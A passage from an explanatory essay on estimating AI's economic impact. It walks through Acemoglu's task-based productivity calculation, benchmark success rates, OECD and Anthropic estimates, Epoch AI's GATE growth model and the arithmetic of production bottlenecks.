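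The best-known application to AI is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, took his inputs from earlier studies. One of them implied that AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the US economy, weighted by wages. Another, about computer vision, suggested that firms could profitably automate 23% of such work within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%, which MIT Sloan rounds to 5%. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one with writers and one with customer-service staff, and got 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%. The gain is then

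0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years. The working-paper version, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, presents this as an upper limit. Acemoglu expects less, about 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success.

GDP should rise somewhat more than TFP, because higher productivity makes new investment worthwhile. If labour receives 60% of income and capital grows at the same rate as output, a 0.66% rise in TFP raises GDP by 0.66% / 0.6, or 1.1%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's published range for the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, so this gain equals roughly four to six months of normal growth.

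The next table shows how the ten-year productivity gain changes with the two inputs.

| Share of costs in affected tasks | 14.4% saving | 30% saving | 50% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.66% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 6% | 10% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 12% | 20% |

If firms used AI for all of the roughly 20% of work that Acemoglu counts as exposed and saved half the cost, the productivity gain would be 15 times his estimate. Neither change seems absurd today, because both experiments he relied on used models older than GPT-4 and the 23% comes from a study of a different technology. But the table also shows that even a large saving has a limited effect when it applies to a small share of the economy. Making 4.6% of the work free would raise productivity by only about 5%.

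The rule is accurate only for small changes. In the bottom-right cell of the table, costs fall from $100 to $80, so the same money buys 25% more of the same mix of goods, and people gain more if they switch to whatever has become cheaper. The rule also covers only existing tasks. A new drug or a kind of work that doesn't exist yet has no share of today's costs, and Acemoglu says nobody knows where such new tasks will come from.

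### Which inputs can a benchmark supply?

A success rate shows whether AI can do a task well enough to be worth trying. GPT-5's break-even success rate in GDPval is about 28%. By that standard, most of the tasks in GDPx and whole projects in the Remote Labor Index would not yet count as affected, because the best models succeed on fewer than one in six.

To estimate the share of work that AI affects and the resulting saving, economists need results for each kind of task as well as an average success rate, because firms can choose where to use AI. If a model succeeds on 78% of attempts at half of the tasks and never on the other half, a firm that tries it on everything saves about 15%, using GDPval's costs. A firm that uses it only on the half where it can succeed saves about 54% on those tasks, or 27% overall.

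Estimates of savings should account for the cost of reviewing AI work and redoing it when it fails. Trying GPT-5 once reduced the expected cost of a GDPval task by only about 15%. With the 74% win rate of the best model in 2026, the cost would fall by 50% if token and review costs stayed the same. These figures come from written assignments, but workers also report losing time to review. In a European Central Bank survey described in *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* (Hürriyet Daily News), users whose output had not increased gave time spent checking and correcting AI results as the most common reason.

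Researchers can weight benchmark results by wages to relate performance on tasks to the wider economy. GDPval's overall score isn't weighted this way, which can make it very misleading. For example, if a model won 90% of comparisons with concierges and 50% with general and operations managers, the plain average would be 70%, but the average weighted by the two occupations' total wages would be barely over 50%.

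A 74% win rate on GDPval does not mean that AI can automate 74% of GDP, as a rough calculation shows. People in the benchmark's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of US GDP. At least 60% of the work in each occupation is digital, so this calculation treats 60% of those wages, or 6% of GDP, as the share AI could affect. A 50% saving on that share would raise productivity by 3% if every employer used AI for all of this work, or by 0.3% if employers used it for a tenth of the work. Both estimates depend on the 220 public tasks representing all the digital work in those occupations, which they almost certainly do not.

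The share of work for which AI is adopted has to be estimated from surveys or records of use, because benchmarks don't measure it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. An estimate that assumed every firm using AI used it for all of its work would therefore greatly exaggerate the gain.

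### The OECD's estimate

In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, estimated that the adoption of AI so far could raise annual multifactor productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. According to Nairametrics (2026), which quotes the OECD's report at length, the OECD describes these as potential gains that economic data don't yet fully reflect. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) likewise makes the gains conditional on wider and more intensive use. The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026), however, calls the range a forecast.

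The OECD has good reasons for this caution. In its survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, between 60% and 75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries used generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% used it for work every day. The gap in adoption between large and small firms widened from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. Many firms use standard tools for isolated tasks. The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) quotes the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, as saying most adopters have not reorganised their work around AI.

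If multifactor productivity grew by an extra 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year for ten years, it would be about 2% to 6% higher at the end. That is three to nine times Acemoglu's estimate, although earlier OECD work used a version of his method. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect sector by sector, combining the gains on individual tasks with each sector's exposure to AI and likely adoption. Across slow, medium and fast adoption, it estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, in highly exposed countries such as the United States and Britain. The gains were up to 50% smaller in several other G7 countries, partly because finance and information technology make up less of their economies.

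Labour productivity rises by more than TFP when firms also give each worker more equipment. *Miracle or Myth?*, another OECD paper, estimates annual gains of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points in TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 in labour productivity. Comparing one economist's TFP estimate with another's labour productivity estimate can therefore make a disagreement look about 50% larger than it is.

A country's gain from AI may depend on trade as well as on its own adoption. *AI meets trade* (2026), a paper written for the OECD, uses a model of many countries and industries to estimate AI's effect on real income per person over the next decade. In a model with trade, a country that uses little AI can still benefit if AI makes its imports cheaper, while an exporter may have to pass some of its savings on to foreign customers.

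So far, gains from AI are hard to find in national statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that the effect on US productivity growth appears small and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three, or about 0.5% a year.

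AI already raises GDP through investment, because a new data centre counts as output even if its chips never make anyone more productive. In December the OECD raised its forecast for global growth in 2026 from 2.9% to 3.2%, partly because of the AI investment boom. That revision is weak evidence of how much work AI can do, and adding it to the benefits from cheaper tasks would wrongly treat both as lasting gains in productivity.

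### Time saved in Claude conversations

Anthropic has tried to measure the time saved in real use instead of in a benchmark or an experiment. In November 2025 it had Claude review 100,000 of its conversations and estimate how long a professional would need for each task with and without AI. By these estimates, Claude reduced the time by about 80%. Anthropic matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by wages and applied Hulten's theorem. It concluded that universal adoption of current AI over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth.

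This left out failed tasks. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report accounted for Claude's success rate, which lowered the gain to 1.2 points a year for the kinds of tasks people bring to its chat service and 1.0 for those that businesses send through its programming interface. If labour receives 60% of income, these gains equal about 0.7 and 0.6 points of TFP, close to the top of the OECD's range. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the OECD considers the potential of adoption to date, while Anthropic assumes that everyone adopts AI within a decade.

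| Estimate | Measure | Gain per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 at most |
| OECD, December 2026 | Multifactor productivity, potential | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, highly exposed countries | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Productivity at their own firms | About 0.5 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Labour productivity | 1.0 to 1.2 |

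Anthropic's estimate of the time saved is probably too high for the economy as a whole. People tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and a conversation doesn't show how long they later spend checking the answer. It is also unclear how well Claude can judge the length of a job from a chat alone. On the other hand, the calculation assumes AI will stay at its late-2025 level for ten years, and models have already improved a great deal since then.

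### GATE

Acemoglu's and Anthropic's calculations start with a fixed set of tasks that AI can affect. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model, released in 2025, is designed to predict how that set will grow. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates how much people invest in AI rather than taking it as an input.

The model has three parts. In the first, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the second, more effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The third part calculates output from the work of people, AI and other capital, and divides that output between consumption and investment. Some of the investment buys more chips and research, which allow AI to do more tasks in the next round.

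Suppose that each year training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become six times as efficient, so effective compute grows 24-fold. If each tenfold increase in effective compute let AI do another 5% of all tasks, the automated share would rise by about seven percentage points a year. If each tenfold increase added only 2%, the share would rise by less than three points a year. Nobody knows the true percentage per tenfold increase, and it probably changes over time. Benchmarks could help to estimate it if developers published the training compute of their models and testers chose tasks that represented the economy.

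With GATE's default settings, growth eventually becomes far faster than any country has achieved, largely because of the assumption that enough compute can automate every task. Acemoglu's 4.6% rules out such an outcome, because even free labour on 4.6% of the work can't transform an economy. GATE makes it expensive to expand investment suddenly, but it leaves out many of the obstacles that slow adoption in real firms, such as the reorganisation the OECD describes. Epoch AI offers the model as a way to explore different assumptions, which users can change in an online version. It is more useful for finding out what very fast growth would require than for predicting next year's GDP.

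### Bottlenecks

The slow steps that hold back a firm can also hold back a whole economy. Economists call tasks complements if each is worth little without the others. *AI Economics* gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients, wait for reviews and appear in court.

To see how much this limits growth, suppose AI makes a share s of all work completely free, and the people who used to do it move to the remaining tasks. If every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most to

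1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. If producers can partly replace expensive tasks with cheap ones, the limit is higher:

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. It is 0 when tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and at 1 or above there is no limit.

| Share of work that becomes free | Maximum output, σ = 0 | Maximum output, σ = 0.5 |
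|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against unlimited growth from partial automation, but a weak one against large gains. Even if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating half of all work at no cost would double output once the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. If that took ten years, it would add about 7% a year, far more than the OECD or Anthropic estimates. Bottlenecks support small estimates only if AI affects a small share of the work or if displaced workers can't do the remaining tasks.

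As AI makes some tasks nearly free, their share of spending shrinks and the share going to tasks that still need people grows. A law firm that already spends almost nothing on drafting gains little from further improvements in drafting. Applying Hulten's theorem over several decades with today's cost shares is therefore a problem, because the predicted savings will change those shares.

People who expect very fast growth reply that the bottlenecks will ease. Firms can build chips and robots much faster than the population can grow. Once machines can do nearly every task, part of their output can pay for more machines, and the number of workers no longer limits production. AI could also speed up the research needed to automate the remaining tasks. Each further step in automation has a larger effect than the one before. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, raising the share of work that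 machines do for free from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum output, from ten times its old level to 20 times.

Research has bottlenecks too, though. In METR's NanoGPT test, most of the money went on experiments, so the total cost would still have been large if running the agents had been free. A clinical trial takes months even if an AI designs it in a minute, and a new generation of robots needs factories, metals and electricity. More capital or better simulations would shorten some of these delays, while others depend on biology or on what people will allow. Two economists can agree on every benchmark score and still predict very different growth rates if one expects the last 10% of tasks to take five years to automate and the other expects them to take 50.
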